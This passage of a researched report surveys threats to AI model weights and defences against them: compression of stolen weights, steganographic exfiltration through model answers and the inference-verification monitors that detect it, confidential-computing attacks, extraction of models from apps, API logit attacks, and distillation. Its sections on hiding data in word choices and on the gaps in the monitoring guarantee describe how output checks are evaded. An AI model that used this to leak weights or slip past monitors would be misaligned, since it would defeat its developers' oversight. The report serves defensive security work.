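Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The repair used one billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of the amount Alibaba used to train the model. When the researchers applied the same repair to random numbers, the result scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have kept most of the model's knowledge. The researchers describe the 1.15-bit version as sixteenfold compression, but compared with the usual 16 bits per parameter it is closer to fourteenfold.

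The larger model did much worse. It lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at the two milder settings the method was about as good as AQLM. The larger model probably did worse partly because the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. These results don't show whether a longer repair would have closed the gap.

Other evidence suggests that big models might be easier to compress. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, to 0.1 bits per parameter, and the rebuilt weights stayed very close to the originals. At that rate a trillion-parameter model would take up 12.5 gigabytes, which could be sent out in 28 hours under a limit of one megabit per second. But the researchers measured only the average squared difference between the weights and never tested whether the rebuilt model worked. That measure also depends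 on the size of the weights, so if the bigger model has smaller weights, its errors will look smaller even when it has lost as much information.

There are further reasons to doubt that a frontier model would survive compression as well as Qwen2-1.5B did. Qwen2-1.5B scores 56.5 on MMLU, so it had few advanced abilities to lose. MMLU is also a multiple-choice exam that asks for short answers, whereas attacking a company's network takes thousands of steps, and small errors can add up. Even Qwen2-1.5B lost more than its exam score suggests, as the probability it gave to the correct next token on ordinary web text fell by about a third on average. A thief would have to repair the damage without the developer's private training data. Some large models also can't be compressed as much, because their developers already store them at four bits per weight.

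If the method does carry over, the repair would be cheap compared with training. At 0.01% of the cost of a $700 million training run, it would come to $70,000. A crime syndicate could easily afford that, but the thieves would also need people who can train a model of that size.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the developer inspects all outgoing traffic and the thief has to hide the weights inside answers to fake customers:

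days needed = compressed size of the model ÷ (bits sent to each user per day × number of fake users × share of those bits that can carry hidden data)

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, up to 200,000 fake users, and hidden data in up to a tenth of the output. At the upper figures, stealing the model through a text-only service would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, it would take 118 days uncompressed and less than four days compressed.

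The time needed depends heavily on the number of accounts. With about 24,000, as many as Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese laboratories, the compressed theft would take more than four years through text and about a month through text and images. The researchers also assumed that the developer has only a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, which gives the 188-day theft an 83 per cent chance of success. If the daily chance were 1 per cent, the thief would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. They left out the computing that the intruder would have to do on the developer's servers to compress the weights, which might raise an alarm.

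The researchers tried three defences that change the weights themselves. In the simplest, they trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. A 13-day transfer would take about a day longer.

Another defence alters the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But the researchers found that a thief could use standard mathematics to convert the pieces into a common form. They recovered a single layer with little effort, though rebuilding a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence isn't enough on its own.

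They preferred a hidden mark recording when and where a copy was in use. It could help to trace a leak, though it doesn't slow a thief down. Adding it took a tenth of a second per layer. The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is far fewer than the billion they used to repair their own stolen model. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

### Checking answers for hidden data

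A traffic limit doesn't separate genuine answers from ones that carry pieces of the weights. An intruder who controls the server could, for example, choose between two words of similar meaning to send a one or a zero. The text would read normally, so filters for strange wording would probably miss it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing a sample of the model's answers on a second, isolated system. The software that runs a model uses random numbers to choose among the likely next tokens, and it generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, the second system should therefore pick almost the same tokens. Any token that the model would not have picked may carry hidden data.

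The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The researchers asked OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points in the answers there was only one continuation, and at most of the rest there were two. With a Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 per cent of points had only one. The checking system has to accept these harmless differences, so an intruder can hide data among them.

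To calculate how much, the researchers set up a game between an intruder and a guard:

1. The intruder, who controls the server that runs the model, receives a random string of bits as long as the model's weights.
2. The intruder writes an answer meant to carry the string to an accomplice outside.
3. The guard, who knows the seed and how the model behaves, either blocks the answer or lets it through.
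4. The intruder wins if the guard lets it through and the accomplice recovers every bit.

The guard's rule counts as secure if it rarely blocks honest answers and gives the intruder almost no better chance of success than guessing would. The researchers assume a very capable intruder, who may know the seed and the model's normal behaviour.

The intruder can send only as much as the accepted choices allow:

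hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the guard would accept at that point)

An intruder can send one bit in a token if the guard accepts two choices for it, and nothing if the guard accepts only one. Without a guard, the intruder can use any token in the vocabulary, which allows about 16 bits per token. In an idealised case where 2 per cent of tokens have two acceptable choices and the rest have one, the average is 0.02 bits per token.

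In practice the guard has to be more tolerant. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real user prompts. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept the hidden data below 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

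Compression would undo much of this protection. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 144 gigabytes, and a thief hiding five gigabytes of data a day would have it in 29 days. Checking works better when combined with a strict traffic limit. At one megabit per second, the compressed model would take 13 days to steal without checking and more than seven years with it.

The paper's abstract puts the false alarm rate below one in a hundred, but its list of results gives 0.01 per cent, or one in ten thousand. The graphs plot the rate in per cent, so the abstract has probably lost a percentage sign. In answers of 500 tokens, the higher rate would produce about five false alarms per answer, and the lower rate about one in every twenty answers. At either rate, the security team has to add up the alarms by customer, machine or day before acting on them. The researchers don't recommend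 one way of doing this, because the best choice depends on how the thief spreads the data.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. The second system already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which typically uses the chips three to five times more efficiently than writing them one by one. If it checks 1 per cent of the traffic, the extra computing should be about a third of a per cent or less. A small random sample can be enough. If one message in a hundred carries hidden data, a sample of 460 messages has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Engineering is probably a larger burden than computing, since the developer has to build and guard a separate system and update it for every new version of the model.

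The guarantee holds only if the intruder cannot control the checking system, alter the log of answers, know which answers will be checked or choose the random numbers. There must also be no side channels, meaning routes other than the text itself, such as the exact timing of each reply. The guarantee does not cover a thief who carries off a disk, uploads the file from an engineer's laptop or copies an encrypted backup from a less guarded system. In the last case, the thief needs only the key from the protected network, and a traffic limit would not stop a key of a few dozen bytes.

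It is also unclear how well the method would work on a commercial service. An intruder could look for prompts that leave the model with more acceptable choices than the 500 prompts did. Many services also speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text, and some versions of this technique would allow more choices too. Against criminals, the check may matter less than the simpler measures, because a gang that has reached the weights will probably try an ordinary file transfer first.

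If the checking system no longer matches the service, alarms will suddenly rise for all customers. A software fault in the service can have the same effect, and Rinberg and colleagues count it as a benefit that the system would also find bugs. A sudden drop to no alarms is more worrying, because honest traffic always produces a few. The security team can test the system by altering some answers on purpose and seeing whether it flags them.

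## Protecting weights while the model runs and on other people's machines

Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights once a server has decrypted them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who or what might then read them in the server's memory: the operating system, the software that divides the server among customers, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access.

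Confidential computing closes much of this gap by keeping data encrypted and isolated even while a program is using it. In *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide research agenda (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research ranked it fourth in importance among possible security projects.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

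The protection depends on the processor, the GPU and a service that holds the key to the weights:

1. The developer stores the encrypted weights on the server and keeps the key in a separate service that it controls.
2. The server's processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own part of the memory. It encrypts that memory with a key that the server's operating system never has.
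3. The GPU starts in confidential mode, closes off a protected region of its memory and agrees on secret keys with the virtual machine. Anyone listening on the connection between the two chips sees only scrambled data.
4. The processor calculates a short code from the software that the virtual machine has loaded, and signs it. The GPU signs a report about itself, using a key derived from one that Nvidia burned into the chip at the factory. Engineers call these signed proofs remote attestation.
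5. The key service checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the codes with its list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

Nvidia first offered this with its H100 chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between several GPUs. The unencrypted memory is a small weakness, because it sits in the same package as the chip and anyone who opens the package will probably destroy it. The unencrypted links are a bigger problem, since a one-terabyte model needs about eight GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links.

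Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is safe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, warn that anyone who takes over the virtual machine has effectively broken the GPU's protection too. An attacker could take over the machine through a flaw in the approved software, and an insider could approve a program that copies the weights. Changes to the list of approved software should therefore need a second person's approval, like access to the weights. Gu and colleagues also found Nvidia's system hard to examine. The company publishes few details, so they had to reconstruct much of the system from patents and intercepted communications.

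### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with confidential mode on and off. The server had eight Nvidia B200 chips from the Blackwell generation.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, one GPU, tuned software | Under 1 per cent |
| Answering questions, four GPUs, model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5 per cent |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3 per cent |
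| Answering questions, one GPU, software as shipped | 35 to 39 per cent |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10 to 13 per cent |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each time the processor gives the GPU a task, the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. Confidential mode made a test program that needed about 181 tasks per token 2.4 times slower. Bundling all the tasks into one recorded sequence cut the slowdown to 4 per cent.

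Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, and they measured its speed but did not test its security. Their figures also cover only one server, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. But the paired tests are a sound method, and the paper includes the bad results. Older hardware did worse when it changed models often. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) loaded several models in turn onto one H100, and it did 45 to 70 per cent more work with confidential mode off. With the mode on, the weights had to be encrypted and decrypted again at each change of model.

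A developer that rents 10,000 chips at $3 an hour would need about 300 more to make up for a 3 per cent slowdown, which would cost roughly $8 million a year. In the earlier hypothetical estimate, halving the risk of theft was worth $2.5 million a year to the developer, so protecting the weights might not justify the expense by itself. Customer demand may make it worthwhile. Gekker and colleagues report that organisations in regulated industries often want assurance that the AI provider's staff cannot read their data, and the same hardware can provide it.

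Training is more expensive to protect. A 10 per cent slowdown would add at least $70 million to a $700 million training run, so many developers will probably leave training, and the copies of the model it produces, outside the protected area. Confidential mode also disables some of Nvidia's tools for diagnosing why a program is slow. Engineers may switch the mode off to solve a problem and forget to switch it back on, so the security team should track how many servers are running without it.

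### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the processor part of this protection. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham put a small circuit board costing less than 50 euros between a server's processor and its memory. The board altered the signals, which gave the team access to memory that Intel's and AMD's protections should have blocked. It worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

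*TEE.fail*, which appeared in October 2025, also works with the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They exploited a shortcut in the encryption, which scrambles the same data the same way each time a program writes it to the same memory address. By recording scrambled values that they could predict, the researchers could recognise them later and work out a secret key.

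Intel's earlier protection for personal computers avoided this weakness but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that design to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Fixing the weakness would require a new encryption engine in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, concludes that waiting for one is not realistic.

Chuang and colleagues stole the key that Intel processors use to authenticate their attestation reports. With it, they could sign a false report for a machine with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own. A gang could use this kind of attack to get the key to the weights without tampering with the developer's server. It could buy a server of the right type, extract its signing key at leisure, and send a false report to the developer's key service. It would also need the encrypted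 weights and a way to reach the key service.

The best defence is to release keys only to processors on a list that the developer has registered as being in a secure place. The stolen signing key belongs to one processor, which would not be on the list, so the key service would reject the gang's request. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, as well as checks that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre. The developer then has to register every replacement processor before it can be used.

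Other attacks need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe extracting a permanent secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors by loading altered firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. With that secret, an attacker can claim to be running any version of the firmware, including the latest. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected traffic inside AMD chips while the protection was being set up, which let them read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the method succeeded every time.

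| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Within reach of a criminal group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Server's motherboard and software | Under 50 euros | Yes, with a bribed technician |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Server's memory slots and operating system | Under $1,000 | Yes, on a server it owns; harder in a guarded data centre |
| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | Full control of the server and its firmware | None | Yes, after a deep break-in |
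| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the server's software as it starts | None | Yes, after a deep break-in |

None of these attacks is too expensive for criminals. Access and skill are bigger obstacles, though attackers need less skill once researchers publish their work. Chuang and colleagues released the plans for their device, according to SecurityWeek, and Shen and Qin released their code. A capable gang could presumably use this material, as TeamPCP used other people's techniques.

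The software attacks deserve more attention from developers, because a hacker who has taken over a server already has most of the access they need. Developers can refuse to release keys to the affected processors. Both attacks interfere with the machine as it starts, so developers can also investigate any unexplained restart or firmware change. Physical attacks require somebody inside the building, but a gang can bribe a technician, so locked cabinets and a second person at every repair are reasonable precautions.

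Most of these researchers targeted keys, but the same methods can reveal a model directly. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights by tracking changes in encrypted memory.

Even with these flaws, confidential computing makes theft harder. An intruder who could otherwise have copied the server's memory now needs an unpatched hardware flaw, a technician's help or a weakness in the approved software. But it is a poor substitute for keeping intruders off the server, and developers need both.

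### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues also propose a new device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would take in questions and send out answers, but it would have no command that returns the weights.

Today's protected areas depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Its chip would keep the weights in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for questions and answers, with fixed pathways between the two. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip attempted an unexpected operation. If somebody opened the case, the module would detect it and erase its secrets. Because the design is simple, engineers might be able to prove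 mathematically that some attacks cannot work, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Banks and others already use sealed devices to guard encryption keys, but those devices contain simple chips. A weight module would need the computing power of a GPU, and a one-terabyte model would need several GPUs, in one enclosure or connected by protected links. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing the tamper resistance alone, and expect the complete module to take several years. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent.

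The proposal is designed to defend against leading states, and a developer worried mainly about criminals has cheaper defenses to put in place first. The module would help most against a bribed technician or a dishonest customer, because a device attached to the memory slots would have nothing to read. If the module could only run the model to answer questions, it would not protect the model during training. A thief could also still imitate the model from its answers. Repairs would be awkward because each firmware update changes what the module reports about itself, and the key service has to accept the new version while rejecting forged ones.

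### Models on phones and in cars

An app that has to work without an internet connection must store its model on the phone. Whoever owns the phone can copy the app's files and, with enough effort, take full control of the phone and read its memory. Even if the developer encrypts the model, the app has to decrypt it on the attacker's device to run it.

Researchers have therefore recovered these models in large numbers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study in which researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Unpacking the apps was enough for 49 per cent of models, or 34 per cent when duplicates were counted only once. A tool called DeMistify got the models working outside their apps in 1,250 of 1,511 cases, or 83 per cent.

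Models can often be extracted even when developers protect them. An older study by Sun and colleagues, which *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites, found that 41 per cent of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that the protection in 66 per cent of the rest could be broken. In total, models could be extracted from about 80 per cent of the apps. Some developers compile the model into machine code, which hides its structure, but according to the 2026 review, a tool called REDLC converted 92.6 per cent of 244 such models back into a usable form.

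Apple's operating systems include hundreds of models, which sort text messages, rank contacts and analyse photos. Apple stores them in an undocumented format, scattered over dozens of folders. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) describes how researchers collected them anyway from Apple's firmware files and from devices whose restrictions they had removed.

Most of these models are small, and many are copies of public ones, so stealing one does far less damage than stealing a frontier model. The thief may care more about getting past the model than owning it. Someone with the model that sorts text messages, for example, could test a fraudulent message against it thousands of times without Apple noticing.

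Cars have the same weakness, because a thief can buy one or get its computer from a scrapyard. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used about 600 euros of equipment to briefly disturb the power supply of the computer behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, which let them take control of it.

Chips that communicate by radio can also be altered to leak weights. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) altered a Wi-Fi transmitter to hide one byte of a model's weights in each transmission. A nearby receiver could collect the largest of their four small models within two hours. A criminal group would find this hard to use, since the chip's designer or manufacturer has to build in the alteration. It also works only for small models, because a one-terabyte model would take a trillion transmissions,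 or more than 30 years at a thousand a second.

### Customers' servers and cloud hosts

Banks, hospitals and government agencies sometimes want a model on their own premises so that their data never leaves. This risks another leak like that of Mistral's miqu model. Confidential computing could let a customer run a model without being able to read it, and Gekker and colleagues list this among its main benefits.

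But the customer's staff have the physical access that Battering RAM and TEE.fail require, possibly for years and with nobody from the developer watching. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers with that access. They assume that whoever runs the data centre is trustworthy, and a developer cannot assume that about a customer. On a customer's premises, confidential computing therefore protects well against hackers who get into the customer's network and against casual copying by staff, but much less well against a gang that has bribed the customer's technician.

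Large cloud companies are safer hosts, because they guard their buildings and a developer can check which machines hold its model. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to introduce confidential computing for models in their data centres. Smaller hosts may have weaker defences. When hackers reached Fireworks AI's research machines through its cloud provider, confidential computing might have kept them from reading the machines' memory. It would have done little against the earlier intruders, who had Fireworks' own credentials.

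### Choices for a developer that must ship a model

The safest choice is to keep the model on the developer's servers and ship only an app that sends it questions. The developer can then correct the model, limit its use or withdraw it. But the app needs a connection, answers take longer, and users have to send their data to the developer.

As a compromise, many developers could ship a small model for simple tasks and keep the strong one on a server. A phone can't hold a frontier model anyway, so the developer gives up little, and a thief who copies the model from a device gets only the small one. Developers should check that the small model contains nothing they want to keep secret, such as the results of training on private data.

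If a valuable model has to be on the device, encrypting and compiling it takes little effort and stops casual copying, but the measurements above suggest that a determined thief will usually succeed. Phones also have a protected area, such as Arm's TrustZone, that the rest of the phone cannot read, but it is usually too small and slow for a whole model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences on mobile devices, lists a method called TEESlice that puts only the sensitive parts there. Many app models are adapted from public ones, so the developer can leave the public part unprotected and protect what it added. This takes more engineering than encrypting and compiling the model, and it ties the model to particular phones.

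To protect weights on customers' servers, a developer can combine confidential computing with a list of registered processors, a contract that allows inspections, and a separately marked copy for each customer to help trace a leak. This effort is worthwhile for a few large customers but probably not for thousands of small ones.

The developer of an app with millions of users should assume somebody will extract the model soon after release. A developer that couldn't accept the weights being published should keep the model on its own servers.

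## Limiting what can be copied or resold through the public service

Developers that keep their weights on guarded servers still have to let customers send questions and read the answers, and outsiders can do the same. Researchers have used these answers to calculate small parts of commercial models, and AI companies have trained their own models on answers from a competitor's model. Criminals mostly use the simpler method of running models on somebody else's account and selling access.

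### Calculating a model from its answers

In 2016, several cloud companies let customers train small prediction models and charge other people to use them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a paying user could often work out the whole model. One common type, logistic regression, estimates the probability p of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay, from d input numbers:

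ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The secrets are the d weights and the constant b. The user chooses the inputs and the service returns p, so each query gives one equation, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all the weights and b.

The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then copied them through the public interface. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The slowest of the four reported copies, a decision tree at BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 queries, so that copy would have cost at most about $20. All four copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested.

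The obvious defence was to return the answer ("will repay") without the probability. The researchers could still build copies that matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These methods don't work on a language model. It has billions of weights, and its input consists of words, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to copy a language model's last layer.

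Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses everything it has read into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer, a table of weights called W, turns this short list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's largest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so each answer contains 32,000 scores but only 8,192 independent pieces of information. In an invented model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five, every set of five scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, the final weight matrix. Anyone who had seen two independent sets could build every later one by mixing them. In a real model, an attacker will find that new sets add nothing once the number of independent sets equals the width. Counting the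 independent sets therefore gives the width, and the same mathematics gives W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that no number of queries can undo.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. By raising the chance of different tokens in turn, the researchers could work out the scores a few at a time. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models and confirmed that the width they found for each was correct.

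| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer is a tiny part of a model. In the largest LLaMA it holds 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent, and nobody can run it by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract anything beyond that layer.

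### Fixing the leak, and what later research recovered

OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The simplest fix is to remove logit bias, but some customers use it to keep answers to a fixed format or vocabulary. A developer could instead let customers ban tokens but not otherwise change their probabilities, which keeps part of the function and stops the attack. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and see probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores would also work, but it would make the scores less useful.

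Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) argues that developers need not change their practice, because customers can use the leak to detect when a developer has quietly replaced the model they pay for. Developers evidently cared more about secrecy than about this benefit. By 2026 most of them showed the probability of only the token the model had chosen and no longer offered logit bias.

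In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could still learn under these restrictions. They sent mixtures of scripts and symbols, which make a model choose its next token almost at random, and repeated each prompt until they had seen the probabilities of enough tokens. They also timed the replies to long prompts, since a model with more layers takes longer to process them.

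Across 32 open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, the method's estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. For models above three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. It used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, with a median of about 400 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's dimensions would cost about $400,000. The researchers did not test the method on a commercial service, where varying hardware and traffic would make the timing harder to interpret.

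A much cheaper way to estimate a model's size is to ask it obscure factual questions, because a model needs more weights to remember more facts. Li (2026) did this with 1,400 questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, but the estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction. Neither method recovers any weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines how queries might reveal the weights of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. It uses a simplified setting, and according to its impact statement, the analysis has no immediate implications.

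Nobody has publicly shown how to extract a working language model from its answers. A criminal would gain almost nothing from the last layer, though a rival could use it to learn roughly what the model costs to run. Hiding probabilities gives most of the available protection, and developers have largely done this. The remaining attack is easy to recognise because one customer sends meaningless prompts, some of them up to a million times, and asks for a single token in reply. Hiding the timing as well would mean delaying some answers for everybody, which doesn't seem worth it just to keep a model's depth secret.

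### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation copies what a model can do without access to its weights. The copier sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions in the area where it wants its own model to improve. It saves the answers, discards the poor ones, and trains its own model, called the student, to give similar answers. The student can have a different design from the teacher. It will not match the teacher on every input, but it may do nearly as well on the tasks the copier cares about.

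The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes out before it replies, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Google normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get the full text by telling Google's Gemini model to keep its thinking in the user's language. The questions covered so many subjects that Google thought the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign in progress and reported that it had protected the reasoning.

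Anthropic reported a much larger total the same month, attributing 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a week or two. OpenAI also reported distillation in February, and both companies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

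NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy.

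Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out that July and August, so they could only have helped to train later versions. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly copied, though OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

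The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for the tokens themselves. For example, ten billion tokens at a hypothetical $25 per million would cost $250,000. The bigger saving is in the research and expert labour that the answers replace.

A distilled copy usually remains weaker than its teacher. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that the copiers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models. This agrees with the tests in which Kimi K3 lagged far behind the best American models at hacking. One possible reason is that copiers can collect only the answers the service gives, so safeguards that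 block dangerous requests also keep the answers to them out of the student's training data.

### Is distillation theft?

Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Its terms of service and those of the other large American developers forbid it. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of terms.

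The accused companies have a plausible defence, because they did not break into anything and the developer was selling its answers to the public. A distiller logs in like any other customer, although the Washington Examiner describes foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks. American companies have distilled competitors' models too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, as OpenAI pointed out, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. The article quotes no reply to the advisory from any of the six Chinese companies. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work without permission.

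The accusations also matter to trade policy. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes an analyst named Qian, who said such beliefs shape how Washington sees its competition with China, whether or not anyone has fully substantiated them. The accusers are commercial rivals of the accused and a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so their claims need more public evidence.

Copying a model through its public service is easiest to call theft when the copier opens accounts under false names or tricks the model into revealing reasoning that the developer withholds. An identified customer who pays full price and trains on ordinary answers has broken a contract, but most people wouldn't call that stealing.

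### What criminals contribute

None of the six companies is a criminal gang, and gangs seem to have little interest in distilling models themselves. Google found that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on existing ones. Sellers advertised Xanthorox as a purpose-built AI for hacking, but it ran on Gemini and other commercial products.

But criminals can supply the accounts. American developers don't offer their services in China, so buyers there use proxies known as transfer stations, which pass on their requests and hide where they came from. The agencies describe a grey market in these proxies and in premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among many developers. Some of the software for pooling and reselling access, such as One API and New API, has many known weaknesses, and Google reports that attackers regularly steal keys from it. A company that buys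 cheap access through a proxy may be using stolen accounts without knowing it.

### Making distillation harder

Since the copier behaves like a customer, every defence affects some honest customers too.

| Measure | How it hinders a distiller | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identity | Thousands of accounts become harder to open | Slower sign-up; people without the right documents lose access; the developer holds more personal data |
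| Limiting use per account | The distiller needs more accounts | Heavy users run out of allowance |
| Comparing accounts with each other | Groups of ordinary-looking accounts become visible | More monitoring; false alarms for companies whose staff share a network |
| Summarising the reasoning | The most useful training text stays hidden | Customers can't check how the model reached an answer |
| Changing answers for suspects | The training data gets worse | A customer suspected by mistake pays for worse answers |

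Limits on each account don't help much against 24,000 accounts with 670 exchanges each. Comparing accounts is more promising. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend looking for, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately, groups of accounts that act in step, and sudden changes in the details that identify a user. An honest company might also run an automated job overnight, so a developer should wait for several signs before acting.

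The agencies also suggest answering suspects with shallower reasoning or an inconsistent style, or silently switching them to a weaker model. This is the most questionable of the measures, because a wrongly suspected customer can't complain about a change nobody has mentioned and might rely on the worse answers for something important. The agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice the change before an innocent customer does. Asking suspects to prove their identity, and closing their accounts if they can't, would be fairer and probably almost as effective.

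Blocked distillers switch automatically to another route, such as a cloud company or a reseller that offers the same model. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, and the White House has promised to share what it knows with them. Competitors would then be exchanging information about their customers, which raises privacy and competition problems. Lawfare doubts that the White House's plan will deter China's laboratories. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) identifies critical limitations in the defences proposed so far. Developers can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but they cannot prevent it while they sell answers to the public.

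### The market in stolen access

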